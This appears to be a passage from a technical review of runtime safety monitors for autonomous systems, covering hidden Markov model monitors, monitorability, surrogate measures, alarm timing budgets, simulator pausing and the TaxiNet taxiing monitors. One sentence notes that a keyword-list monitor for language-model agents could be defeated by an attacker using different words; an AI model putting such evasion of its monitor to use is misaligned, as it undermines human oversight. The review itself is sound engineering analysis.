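Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, study a monitor that has to work out which of two known systems, such as a healthy one and a faulty one, is producing its observations. They show that two systems can behave differently and yet be impossible to tell apart reliably from a single run, however long it lasts. Suppose that a healthy sensor's first reading is high half the time, a faulty sensor's first reading is high two-thirds of the time, and all later readings have the same probabilities for both, regardless of the first. Only the first reading helps the monitor tell them apart. If both kinds of sensor are equally common, even the best guess is wrong in 5 out of 12 cases, no matter how many readings the monitor takes.

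Kiefer and Sistla prove that a monitor can make its error arbitrarily small only if the total variation distance between the two systems is 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to the same set of observation sequences. In the sensor example, the distance is only 1/6. When the distance is 1, the probability of error falls exponentially with the number of observations, so relatively few extra readings make a monitor much more reliable. A computer can check this condition in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the models' size. Engineers with good models of the healthy and faulty systems could therefore check in advance whether waiting for more data will help.

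### The cost of estimating the risk

A monitor with a complete hidden Markov model can calculate M* without listing every path. It keeps one probability for each state and updates these after every observation, a method called filtering. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of a vehicle beside a runway. The vehicle starts on the right and moves to the middle with probability 1/2. The sensor then reports "middle", which it does with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. Multiplying the probabilities gives 3/8 for the middle and 1/6 for the right, which become 9/13 and 4/13 when scaled to add up to 1. The monitor can then discard the observation and keep only these two numbers.

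Filtering becomes harder when some events have no known probability. For example, the driver of the vehicle may cross or wait, and there may be no data on how often drivers do either. Junges and colleagues treat such choices as nondeterministic, meaning that each is possible but has no assigned probability. A model with both probabilities and nondeterministic choices is a Markov decision process. To be safe, the monitor has to report the highest risk that any combination of choices could produce.

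If a system has only nondeterministic choices, the monitor can keep a list of the states the system might be in. If it has only probabilities, one distribution over the states is enough. If it has both, the monitor has to keep a set of distributions, because each combination of choices leads to a different one. If the third reading in the runway example is "left", the probability that the vehicle is still in the middle is about 0.01% with one combination of choices and almost 3% with another.

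This set can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues construct systems with 2n + 1 states for which the monitor has to keep 2ⁿ distributions. The states include n pairs, and the system is equally likely to be in any of the pairs. Within each pair, an unknown choice determines which of the two states the system is in. Each combination of choices gives a separate distribution, so for a system with 41 states the monitor has to keep more than a million.

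Junges and colleagues prove that in some systems the monitor cannot safely discard any of the distributions, because each could become the one with the highest risk, depending on how the trace continues. They also show that rounding small probabilities down to zero can make the risk estimate wrong by any amount. In one of their examples, a monitor ignores a state with a probability of 1/4 and then receives an observation that only this state can explain.

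Their solution is to store the trace and hand the whole problem to a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a model. The method has four steps:

1. Make a copy of the system's states for each observation in the trace, so that the first copy represents the first moment, and so on.
2. From each state in the last copy, add a transition to a new "violation" state, with a probability equal to the risk of that state. The remaining probability leads to a "safe" state.
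3. Wherever a state does not match the observation at that moment, send the system back to the start.
4. Calculate the highest probability of reaching the "violation" state that any combination of choices allows.

The third step has the same effect as running the system repeatedly and discarding every run that does not match the trace. This gives exactly the risk that the monitor needs. The calculation takes polynomial time, so it avoids the exponential growth, but the model grows with every new observation, whereas a filter replaces its old estimate with a new one.

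Junges and colleagues tested both methods on eight models, with 50 traces for each and a limit of one second per observation. On a runway model whose sensor has its own changing internal state, filtering completed none of the 50 traces of 100 observations, while the model-checking method completed them all. On a runway model with a simpler sensor, filtering completed all 50 traces even with 500 observations, because the unknown choices hardly affected its estimates. Model size did not reliably predict difficulty. Filtering handled a model with 377,101 states but completed only one of 50 traces on another with 2,161. An engineer would therefore have to try both methods on their own model.

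### Doing the calculation in advance

Van der Maas and Junges do most of the work before deployment. Their monitors are finite automata, with a fixed set of states and a table that determines the next state after each observation. Some states mean "alarm". For the icy road, three states are enough: no icy readings in a row, one, and two or more. Such a monitor calculates no probabilities during operation, needs very little memory and, if small, is easy to inspect. It therefore suits the criteria of implementability and trustworthiness.

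Someone still has to check that the automaton raises an alarm on the right traces, and the number of possible traces grows exponentially with their length. Van der Maas and Junges prove that this checking problem is coNP-complete. Given a trace that the automaton misjudges, anyone can confirm the error quickly, but no known method finds such traces efficiently in every case. Even approximating the risk of the most dangerous trace is hard.

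In practice, the problem is often manageable. In one prototype, a learning algorithm builds an automaton, a verification program searches for a trace that the automaton misclassifies, and the learning algorithm uses that trace to improve the next automaton. This repeats until the verification program proves that no errors remain. The prototype produced automata that are provably correct on 10²² traces, for hidden Markov models with thousands of states. The proofs cover only traces up to a fixed length, and they assume that the model describes the real system exactly.

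### Learning a model with uncertain probabilities

Nobody has an exact model of a real aircraft and its surroundings, so Skurka and colleagues learn a model from simulated runs. A probability estimated from a few runs can be far from the true value, so they use an interval hidden Markov model, which gives each transition a range of probabilities. The monitor outputs the highest risk that these ranges allow. They prove that it never underestimates the risk as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges. Choosing a value from a range is similar to making a nondeterministic choice, so they can adapt the model-checking method to calculate the risk in polynomial time.

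The ranges start wide, then narrow as data accumulate. Suppose the initial range for "the vehicle crosses the runway" is 0.01 to 0.99, and this range has the same weight as ten observations. If the vehicle crosses on 2 of its first 10 opportunities, the updated range is 0.105 to 0.595. If it crosses on 20 of its first 100, the range is 0.18 to 0.27. When new data conflict with the current range, the method can give less weight to the earlier data.

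Ranges for rare situations stay wide for a long time, which makes the monitor overestimate the risk there. To correct this efficiently, the learning program runs the monitor on sample traces and compares the highest and lowest risk the ranges allow for each trace. Where the gap is large, it runs more simulations in that part of the model. On one benchmark, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states. On a small airport benchmark, it made little difference.

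The learning program receives full system paths, including the true states, although the finished monitor receives only traces. This is legitimate, as is labelling with ground truth, but it makes the method dependent on a simulator, especially because the additional runs must start from states that the program selects. The developers must also know in advance which variables make up the state and which transitions are possible.

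Skurka and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the ranges shrink to the exact probabilities, so the monitor becomes the ideal one for the system that produced the runs. If that system is a simulator whose probabilities differ from those of the real world, the monitor becomes the ideal one for the simulator.

### How accurate the learned monitors were

Skurka and colleagues tested their method on models of a plane landing near ground traffic, a robot avoiding another robot, and the board game snakes and ladders. Because these test systems are themselves fully specified models, they could calculate the ideal monitor and use it as a reference. They compared the interval model with three alternatives that learned from the same number of runs:

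- **An ordinary hidden Markov model** has a single estimate for each probability.
- **Regression** fits a formula that predicts the risk directly from the trace.
- **Conformal prediction** adds a margin of error to the predictions of a neural network, based on how wrong the network was on other data.

On the small and medium-sized benchmarks, with all variables available, the interval monitor missed fewer violations than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, even though the ideal monitor's estimates are the most accurate. This is because the interval monitor overestimates the risk, so its estimates exceed any given threshold on more traces. Its false alarm rate was only modestly higher than the ideal monitor's.

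The ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces in one of the robot benchmarks. The errors there were mostly small, but they can be large where data are scarce. Skurka and colleagues built an extra benchmark with some states the system rarely reaches, and the ordinary model rated some of its highly dangerous traces as low-risk. The interval model had wide ranges for these states, so it overestimated the risk.

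Regression did not reproduce how the ideal monitor's error rates change with the threshold, and conformal prediction was much less accurate. Skurka and colleagues attribute conformal prediction's lower accuracy to its design, which assumes that the system is deterministic. They describe both methods as learning purely from observable data, without knowledge of the system's structure, whereas the interval learner received the true states and a list of the possible transitions. Part of the interval learner's advantage may therefore come from this extra information rather than from its algorithm.

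They also withheld some system variables from the learner on four benchmarks. This is closer to practice, where developers cannot be sure they have included every variable that matters. The theorem about reaching the ideal monitor no longer applies in this case. The interval monitors were generally less accurate than those given all the variables. On snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk of some traces, and at some thresholds it missed more violations than the ideal monitor. The alternatives did worse, and regression missed far more violations.

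Wide ranges thus protect against too little data, but they give no guarantee when the model is missing a variable. If a model of TaxiNet had no variable for skid marks, it would average over marked and unmarked stretches of runway. More runs would only narrow the ranges that the monitor reports around that average.

No method learned a reasonable monitor on the two largest benchmarks, airport models with 10,760 and 21,520 states, where the monitor had to assess traces of 125 observations. For the larger model, the full version did not finish within 12 hours, so the results come from the version with variables withheld. The interval monitors still avoided underestimating the risk, but their estimates were far from the ideal ones. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were too rare in the data. The benchmarks on which the method worked had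 at most 2,161 states, which is very few for a physical system. Dividing an aircraft's position, heading and speed into 30 values each would already give 27,000 states.

### Requirements that no trace can settle

All of this assumes that someone who knew the system's true path could tell whether it had violated its requirement. For some requirements, even a monitor with perfect sensors could not tell. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) discusses a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. One possible requirement is that the rover always eventually inspects tank 1, meaning that it keeps returning to the tank forever. A monitor can never report a violation, because the rover might still go back. It can never report success either, because the rover might stop after its next visit.

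Under the usual definition, a requirement is monitorable if a definite verdict always remains possible, whatever has happened so far. Developers normally avoid requirements that fail this test. Ferrando and Cardoso argue that some of them are still worth monitoring in part. In their example, the rover reads low radiation until one of two things happens:

- If it reads high radiation, it must eventually move to a decontamination zone.
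- If it reads medium radiation, it must keep returning to inspect the tanks.

Any other event at this stage is a violation, which the monitor can report at once. After a high reading, it can confirm success when the rover sets off for decontamination. After a medium reading, no later event can lead to a verdict.

A conventional monitor would output "inconclusive" from then on and continue to use memory and processing time. Ferrando and Cardoso add a fourth verdict, "give up", to the usual "satisfied", "violated" and "inconclusive". Their program takes an existing monitor automaton and checks whether each inconclusive state can still lead to a state with a definite verdict. If it can't, the program changes that state's output to "give up", and the system can shut the monitor down when it reaches that state. For the requirement about tank 1, the monitor outputs "give up" from the start.

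Changing the requirement is often the better solution. If the rover must inspect the tank at least once an hour, the monitor can report a violation as soon as an hour passes without an inspection. Ferrando and Cardoso accept that rewriting is the best choice in simple cases like this one, although the new requirement may be less general.

Knowledge about the system can also make a verdict possible. Henzinger and Saraç, in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, consider the requirement that an acknowledgement follows every request. On its own, this requirement is not monitorable, because the acknowledgement could always come later. Now assume that if a second request arrives before the first is acknowledged, the system will never send another acknowledgement. The monitor can then report a violation at the second request.

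A stronger assumption can also make monitoring impossible. Suppose a robot must never enter a restricted area and must eventually stay at its dock for good. A monitor can report a violation if the robot enters the area. If we assume the robot never enters it, only the dock requirement is left to check, and no finite trace can show whether the robot will meet it.

A monitor's verdict may be wrong if it rests on a false assumption. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021) build monitors from a requirement and a full or partial model of the system. These monitors also check whether the trace is consistent with the model. If it is not, engineers know they can no longer rely on the verdicts.

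### Measuring something else instead

A requirement can be easy to state and have a definite answer even when no sensor measures the quantity it concerns. *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (Cox, Coutino and colleagues, 2023) proposes a series of questions for such cases. Engineers first ask whether the available data show directly that the system meets the requirement. If not, they ask whether a surrogate measure, a related quantity that the system can observe, could replace the missing one. If there is no surrogate, they ask whether a violation would have a recognizable symptom. If it would not, they have to redesign the system to supply more data.

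The paper's worked example is a radar detector that must not produce too many false detections. The radar has no access to its targets' true positions, so it cannot count its false detections directly. But a real target moves along a fairly smooth track, whereas false detections are scattered almost at random. The monitor therefore predicts each position from the earlier ones and gives each new detection a probability of being real, which is lower the further the detection is from the prediction. From these probabilities, the monitor estimates the rate of false detections and how certain this estimate is.

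Cox and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated track with 1,000 detections, of which 8 were false. The requirement was at least 95% confidence that the rate of false detections was no higher than 1.8%. The true rate was 0.8%, well within the limit, but the monitor needed about 800 detections to reach the required confidence. Until then, it reported to the operator that the confidence bound had not been met. Cox and colleagues say a real application would need an estimator that works with fewer detections.

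The surrogate is valid only if real targets move smoothly. If an aircraft made a sharp turn, the monitor could classify genuine detections as false. The monitor has a setting for how much deviation from a smooth track is normal. In the simulation, Cox and colleagues chose this setting by comparing the track with and without the false detections. A radar in service never has the track without false detections, so the simulated result may be better than a real radar could achieve.

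### Assumptions that the sensors can check

*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) applies the ideas of surrogates and assumptions to a system whose surroundings are largely unknown. The designers of a self-driving car cannot list every object it will meet, let alone describe how each will behave. Seshia proposes that they instead analyse the car, including its controller and sensors, and derive the conditions under which it is certain to be safe. They must express these conditions using the car's state, sensor readings and commands, so that a monitor can check them during operation.

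In Seshia's example, a car drives at 20 metres per second past a line of five slower cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. The true requirement is that the car's distance to every object always stays above zero. No monitor can check this, because the car has no list of all objects and the requirement has no time limit. Seshia replaces it with a weaker requirement, that the distance to every object the sensors detect stays above zero for the next two seconds. The weaker requirement is acceptable only if meeting it guarantees the true one during those two seconds. It does in this example, because the lidar covers the whole scene and Seshia assumes that its measurements are perfect.

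The next step is to work out what the other cars must not do. Seshia assumes that the self-driving car brakes as soon as it detects a car moving into its path, and that it stops within 40 metres. The self-driving car is then safe if the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the second nearest at less than 0.5 metres per second. The other three are beyond the braking distance, so their movements do not matter yet. The monitor checks the two speeds every few milliseconds, with each new set of sensor readings.

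These limits are too loose. Seshia allows two seconds for the car to stop, but a car that brakes evenly from 20 metres per second and stops after 40 metres takes four. The neighbouring cars therefore have two more seconds to drift into its path, so the limits on their sideways speed should be lower. This kind of mistake is easy to make even in a simple case, and Seshia calls the manual reasoning tedious and wants algorithms to do it.

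The monitor must also be able to check the derived conditions using little time and memory, ideally an amount that stays constant as the trace grows. The conditions must fail well before the safety requirement does, to give enough lead time.

Seshia describes an algorithm that derives such conditions for a simple case, in which one car must follow another on a road divided into squares while a third car may block its view. The algorithm treats the task as a game between the following car and its surroundings, and graphs all the ways the surroundings can force a failure. It then looks for the set of steps with the lowest total penalty whose removal from the graph would block every route to failure. Each step must come at least a chosen number of moves before the failure. When one of these steps occurs, the monitor raises an alarm and a human driver takes over. With a warning time of one move,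 the algorithm found three such steps.

The algorithm works on small problems that engineers can divide into squares or similar units, and Seshia expects it to be hard to scale up. It also relies on a very simple sensor model, in which the car sees exactly two squares ahead unless something is in the way. Seshia argues that sensors are easier to model realistically than surroundings, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. But the whole guarantee then depends on the sensor model. If the lidar fails to detect a car in the next lane, none of the conditions apply to that car, and the monitor raises no alarm when the car pulls out.

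## Timing measurements: whether an alarm comes early enough

A monitor that estimates risk perfectly is still useless if its alarm comes too late. Once a hazard becomes detectable, the sensors must measure it, the monitor must compute a verdict, the system must switch to the fallback controller, and the fallback must complete its manoeuvre, all before the hazard does harm.

### The time budget

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². A car that brakes evenly at a rate a from a speed v stops after v²/2a, which is 33.3 metres here. If the car first detects an obstacle at 40 metres, it has 6.7 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.33 seconds. Everything that happens before the brakes act must fit into this time. For an obstacle at distance d, the time available is:

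T = d/v − v/2a

The car travels 2 metres during each 0.1 seconds of delay. If it exceeds its budget by 0.1 seconds, it hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s, or about 18 km/h. The budget also shrinks quickly as speed increases. It is 1.4 seconds at 15 m/s but zero at 21.9 m/s, so at that speed an instant alarm would only just prevent the collision.

Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, use a related formula to limit the speed of a car with adaptive cruise control:

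V_safe = √(V_f² + 2K(d − S_d))

V_f is the speed of the car in front, K is the braking rate, d is the distance between the cars and S_d is the smallest distance allowed. For a stationary obstacle at 40 metres, with K = 6 m/s² and S_d = 0, the formula gives a speed limit of 21.9 m/s. It has no term for delay, so a car driving exactly at the limit is safe only if its brakes act immediately.

The delay before an alarm can be almost twice the monitor's computation time. Suppose a monitor takes 0.1 seconds per verdict and starts on the newest observation as soon as it finishes the previous one. If an obstacle comes into view just after the monitor has started, the current verdict will miss it. The monitor starts on an observation that includes the obstacle almost 0.1 seconds later and needs another 0.1 seconds to finish. By then the car has used 4 of its 6.7 metres.

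Infrequent observations cause a similar delay. Sarwar and colleagues' program takes 4.67 milliseconds on average to respond to an event, but it receives new readings only once a second. At 20 m/s, the car travels 9 centimetres during the computation and 20 metres between readings. The program can issue commands between readings because it calculates how the distance will change, assuming that the car in front keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes just after a reading, the program cannot respond to the braking for almost a second.

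The time available also depends on the task. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a robot can plan its task slowly while it makes rapid corrections to its contact with an object. A computation time acceptable for a monitor that checks the plan could be far too long for one that must detect a slipping grip.

### Computation time, prediction horizon and lead time

Papers on monitors often give one figure for timing, which may be the computation time (how long the monitor takes to produce a verdict), the prediction horizon or the lead time. Developers choose the horizon, but they have to measure the lead time.

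In the example, the car would reach the obstacle after 2 seconds without braking. It needs 33.3 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.67 seconds at full speed, so it must start braking at least 1.67 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. The lead time must therefore be at least 1.67 seconds plus the switching time. Sensing and computation happen before the alarm, so any delay there shortens the lead time.

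A monitor with a 5-second horizon can still give less than 1.67 seconds of lead time. Suppose a child runs into the road 15 metres ahead of the car. The monitor has no evidence of the danger until then, so it can raise the alarm at most 0.75 seconds before the collision. A test that only checks whether a collision followed within 5 seconds would count this alarm as correct, although the car cannot stop in time. An alarm can also come too late if the evidence builds up gradually and the estimated risk takes too long to cross the threshold.

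Even a timely alarm helps only if the fallback can handle the situation. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that predicts the effects of each driving command and rejects those that would make the car unsafe or prevent it from completing its mission, for example by skipping a required checkpoint. In simulations with randomly timed faults, predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72%. Predicting eight steps ahead added only one more percentage point.

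In the main experiment, 30 of the 108 runs failed. The fallback had taken over in all 30 but could not save the mission. The monitor had detected the fault late or not at all in only nine. Tsai and Hariri mostly blame the fallback, which could do little more than slow down and stay in its lane, often in dense traffic. But they measured only how often the monitor detected faults, not how long before the failure. An earlier alarm might have given the same fallback enough room in some of these runs.

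### Measured computation times

Published computation times range from microseconds to tens of milliseconds. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports the shortest average time in the table below, excluding very simple monitors. Its monitor supervises language-model agents that act by calling software tools. In one simulated example, an agent plans medical evacuation flights, and the monitor checks each tool call against rules on location, timing and content before it takes effect.

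| Source | Monitor | Time per verdict | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skurka and colleagues | Ordinary hidden Markov model | 1.8 ms | Server processor, 16 cores |
| Skurka and colleagues | Interval hidden Markov model | 20 ms | Server processor, 16 cores |
| Skurka and colleagues | Regression | 0.003 ms | Server processor, 16 cores |
| Skurka and colleagues | Conformal prediction | 1.6 ms | Nvidia A100 graphics processor |
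| Sarwar and colleagues | Cruise control safety layer | 4.67 ms | Intel i5 laptop processor |
| Tsai and Hariri | Five driving monitors | 0.003 to 12.2 ms | Not named |
| Kekatos and colleagues | Monitor for language-model agents | 0.005 ms | Apple M4 Pro |

All of these times would fit within the car's 0.33-second budget. The slowest monitor, at 20 milliseconds, would use 6% of it, and the car would travel 0.4 metres in that time. But Skurka and colleagues measured these times on a model with only 2,161 states and traces of 12 observations, using a processor built for data centres. They did not try to optimize the monitor's speed. If the car's own computer were ten times slower, each verdict would take 0.2 seconds. An obstacle that appeared just after the monitor started computing a verdict could then go undetected for 0.4 seconds, which is longer than the budget.

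The figures also leave out much of the work that a real system has to do. Skurka and colleagues' monitors receive finished observations, such as the approximate position of another robot, which a physical robot would first have to extract from sensor data. Kekatos and colleagues exclude the language model's decision time and any network delay. This is reasonable for their application, because a tool call can wait until the monitor has checked it. But a car keeps moving during the check, so the time available has to cover every stage from sensing to braking.

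Most of the figures are averages, but even the slowest verdict has to meet the deadline. Kekatos and colleagues report an average of 5.2 microseconds, but one verdict in 100 takes longer than 13.3 microseconds. Checks that only look up a value take about 1.4 microseconds, and those that search a map for the shortest path take longer. A difference of a few microseconds hardly matters, but the same proportional spread would be dangerous in a monitor that averages 0.2 seconds. If that monitor ran continuously, one of its slowest 1% of verdicts would come about every 20 seconds.

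### How engineers keep monitors fast

A monitor can save time by using only the most recent observations. This limits calculations that would otherwise grow with the trace, such as the model-checking method described earlier. However, the monitor can then no longer distinguish situations that differ only in their earlier history, such as one icy reading and two in the icy road example.

Small decision trees are fast because they make few comparisons. A tree with three levels makes at most three comparisons per verdict, but it can sort situations into at most eight groups. For the simpler TaxiNet monitor, those eight groups would have to cover thousands of input combinations. If one group contained both dangerous and harmless situations, the monitor would make errors that a larger tree could avoid.

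Engineers can also replace a learned component with a fixed rule. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor searches text for words on a list, which takes microseconds. They acknowledge that an attacker could defeat it by using different words. A trained text classifier might recognize the meaning, but would probably take longer to run.

Engineers can also generate the monitor automatically from its specification. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues describe how the tools for RTLola calculate a monitor's memory needs before it runs. The tools can then translate the specification into software or into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip whose wiring engineers can configure after manufacture. R2U2, another monitoring tool, also runs on an FPGA and has checked sensor values passing over the control bus of NASA's Robonaut2 robot. Like other hardware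 probes, this setup gives the monitor less information, in this case only the values that the bus carries.

R2U2's specifications are made up of true-or-false statements with time limits. One rule requires an experimental NASA aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. A chip can evaluate this rule very quickly, but the rule treats an aircraft at 100 feet the same as one at 599 feet. Like the climbing rule described earlier, it also allows no alarm until the time limit has passed, so the lead time is zero however fast the chip is.

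### Simulators that wait for the monitor

Many simulators stop the simulated world while the software under test is computing. CARLA, a driving simulator, has a server that runs the simulation and a client that controls it. In synchronous mode, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the server waits for a "ready to go" message from the client before it computes the next step. The simulator runs in asynchronous mode by default and does not wait, but CARLA's *Foundations* recommends synchronous mode for producing training data and for deploying an agent. In asynchronous mode, a slow client could lose sensor data or mix up data from different moments.

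Suppose that each simulation step represents 0.05 seconds, and the client runs a monitor that takes 2 seconds per verdict. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 1 metre per step. The simulation pauses after each step until the monitor finishes, so the monitor delivers a verdict for every metre of road. On a real road, the car would travel 40 metres while the monitor worked on a single verdict, and would reach any obstacle within that distance before the alarm.

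Drone simulators can work in a similar way. PX4's *Simulation* describes a "lockstep" mode, in which the simulator sends sensor readings to the autopilot software and waits for its motor commands before computing the next movement. Project AirSim's *PX4 Lockstep Mode* explains that this lets the autopilot behave normally even when the simulator is unusually slow. Lockstep hides a monitor's delay only if the autopilot waits for the monitor. A monitor that runs separately could seem slower than it is, because a powerful desktop computer can run the simulation at 6 to 10 times real speed.

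The problem affects widely used benchmarks. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the driving benchmark Bench2Drive uses CARLA's synchronous mode, so it cannot realistically represent delays in computation. *Reflex* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing simulation benchmarks for robots in general. That criticism is slightly too broad, because at least one robot benchmark keeps the simulation running during computation. But its delays depend on the graphics processor that runs the test, so they may not match those of the deployed robot.

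A simulator that runs slowly can also make the delay seem shorter than it is. In *Patronus* (2026), a driving system with a large AI model took a median of 10.9 seconds per inference while sharing a graphics processor with the CARLA simulator. The simulation ran at less than half of real speed, so only about 5 seconds of simulated time passed during that delay.

Results from paused and unpaused simulations are not comparable. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) compares two robot systems on a task that both completed. One took 57.7 seconds of simulated time, but the simulation paused whenever that system called its language model. The other took 101.9 seconds, including the time it spent planning, so the figures do not show which robot would finish first in reality.

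Developers can keep using synchronous mode and add the delay artificially. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this in CARLA by continuing to apply the previous command for a set time after the car has computed a new one. The result is realistic only if developers measure the delay on the computer that the real system will use.

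### How much performance delay costs

In a conventional computer vision test, an object detector receives an image, takes as long as it needs, and is scored on how well its answer matches that image. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, instead compared the detector's most recent answer at each moment with where the objects were at that moment. A slow detector loses points because the cars and pedestrians have moved by the time it answers.

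On video from city streets, counting the processing delay reduced average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 38.0 to 6.2. Li and colleagues raised it to 17.8 by tracking objects, forecasting their movement and scheduling the processing better. They also simulated having an unlimited number of graphics processors, which raised the score only to 20.3. Extra processors let the system process more images at once, but each image still takes just as long.

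Counting delay can also reverse the ranking of two systems. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) found that larger models for tracking objects scored better than smaller ones in conventional tests, but worse on average when delay was counted. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) reports that counting delay lowers scores only slightly for detectors that finish each image before the next one arrives, and that the loss grows as detectors fall behind.

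More recent experiments add delay to systems that control a vehicle, so that late decisions affect what happens next. *SWIFT* (2026) did this on Bench2Drive, with 660 simulated runs for each delay. The driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, was 75.62 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.24 with 500 milliseconds and 11.32 with one second. The drop reflects both outdated information and less frequent decisions, which fell to one per second as the delay increased.

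*DriveWLA* (2026) compares paused and unpaused simulations of the same 436 driving scenarios. Each decision took 1.61 or 1.73 seconds, depending on the settings. Without pauses, the overall score fell from 38.39 to 26.31 with the faster setting and from 41.47 to 29.40 with the slower one. However, the scores for avoiding collisions and for keeping enough time before a possible collision improved, possibly because the car completed less of its route and so had fewer opportunities to crash. A fall in the overall score is therefore not a direct measure of danger.

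Short delays can matter even at low speeds. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu et al., 2026) tested robot arms handling objects that moved at 0.1 m/s. Adding a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another, although the object moved only 1 centimetre in that time. The robot stood still while it computed, which disrupted tasks that needed continuous movement. It also acted on older information, which mattered most in tasks that needed precision.

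The average age of the information is (H − 1)/2 + L steps, where H is the number of actions the robot carries out before it computes again and L is the delay in steps. With five actions per computation and steps of 50 milliseconds, the average age is 100 milliseconds without delay and 200 milliseconds with a delay of two steps.

These experiments tested detectors, trackers and controllers, so their percentages do not apply to monitors. But the effect of delay is easier to calculate for a monitor. A controller's delay changes how the machine moves, so developers have to rerun the simulation to see the effect. A monitor does not influence the machine until it raises an alarm, so developers can take the lead times recorded in a paused simulation, subtract the delay measured on the real computer, and count any alarm that is now too late as missed. For the car in the example, an alarm 1.8 seconds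 before the collision would seem early enough if the brakes acted at once. If the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to produce it, the real lead time is 1.6 seconds, and the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.

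## Simulation experiments: what they measured and how they can flatter a monitor

The experiments in *EvoEye* use two kinds of data from each simulated run. The simulator provides the ground truth, which is the exact position, speed and heading of every vehicle in every frame. The car's driving software provides internal signals, such as the obstacles it has detected and the path it has planned. The monitor receives only the internal signals. After the run, the developers use the ground truth to determine whether and when the car collided, so that they can label the training data and score the alarms.

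Ground truth can legitimately be used to score a monitor, but not as an input to it. Even when ground truth is kept out of the inputs, a simulated score may still be unrealistic, because it also depends on how clean the simulated signals are, which situations the tester chose, and which controller was driving.

### How VerifAI prepares its training data

VerifAI, the toolkit that Torfah and colleagues used for TaxiNet, removes unobservable and unreliable signals from a run in a step called projection. Developers can then add filters, which calculate new inputs for the monitor from the remaining signals. For example, a filter could summarize how the aircraft's heading has changed so far, so that the monitor can use information from earlier in the run without storing the whole trace.

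The program next cuts the trace into fixed-length windows. The right length depends on the hazard. TaxiNet recovers from a small patch of skid marks but not from a long stretch, so a window must be long enough to distinguish the two.

To label each window for TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues set a prediction horizon of five time steps and examined the ten steps after that. They labelled the window safe if the aircraft met its requirement in at least eight of those ten. For example, the label for a window ending at step 100 depends on steps 106 to 115. This rule deliberately ignores short deviations, so a monitor can score well without predicting them, however large they are.

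Some windows are identical but have different labels. This happens when the trace lacks the signal that would distinguish them, or when the simulator behaves slightly differently from run to run. Developers can take the cautious option described earlier and label all the copies unsafe, or they can average the margins by which the aircraft stayed inside the limit after each copy. The average margin does not estimate the risk of a violation, however. If the aircraft stayed inside the limit by 1.0 m and 0.8 m after two copies of a window and exceeded it by 0.6 m after a third, the average margin is +0.4 m, so all three copies count as safe even though one led to a violation.

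The last step is to learn a rule from the labelled windows. Torfah and colleagues chose an algorithm that finds the decision tree with the lowest weighted error. An exact learning algorithm would look for the simplest rule that reproduces every label, which they consider unsuitable because simulated data are noisy and the number of possible inputs is large.

Approximate methods of this kind typically come with a guarantee that, given enough training data, the monitor will with high probability be right about most traces. The guarantee applies only to traces from the same distribution as the training data. In the TaxiNet simulations, it rained in a third of the runs and the aircraft started at any angle up to 30 degrees off the centreline. The guarantee therefore does not cover an airport with different weather, or a runway that looks different from the one in X-Plane.

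### The TaxiNet monitors

Torfah and colleagues required the aircraft to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there, which is less strict than Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. The 500 runs produced the two monitors described earlier, one with skid marks as an input and one without.

The simpler monitor provides some evidence that the procedure finds real causes. Its alarms on clear afternoons matched the shadow problem that Fremont and colleagues had already diagnosed by hand, and it raised far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, when the aircraft casts no visible shadow. But without error rates, we cannot tell how many violations either monitor predicted, how many of its alarms were false, or how much the skid marks helped.

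The result also depends on the fallback, which was a mock controller instead of a human pilot. A real pilot who was not already steering would need time to notice the alarm and understand the situation. In the earlier example of an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the centreline, a two-second delay would let it drift another 1.7 metres sideways.

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes a demonstration in which Cofer's team also tested its monitors in simulation. To produce failures, the team deliberately trained the network badly. In two examples from Cofer's presentation, a network trained only on morning images had to steer at 4 pm, and one trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the monitors kept the aircraft on the runway in every case in the test data where the network would have steered it off.

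That is a strong safety result, but a system that halted the aircraft at the slightest sign of a problem could achieve it too, and Cofer's presentation gives no false alarm rate. A badly trained network is also likely to make large errors, which are easy to detect by comparing its output with an independent position estimate. A well-trained network might fail less often but in ways that are harder to detect.

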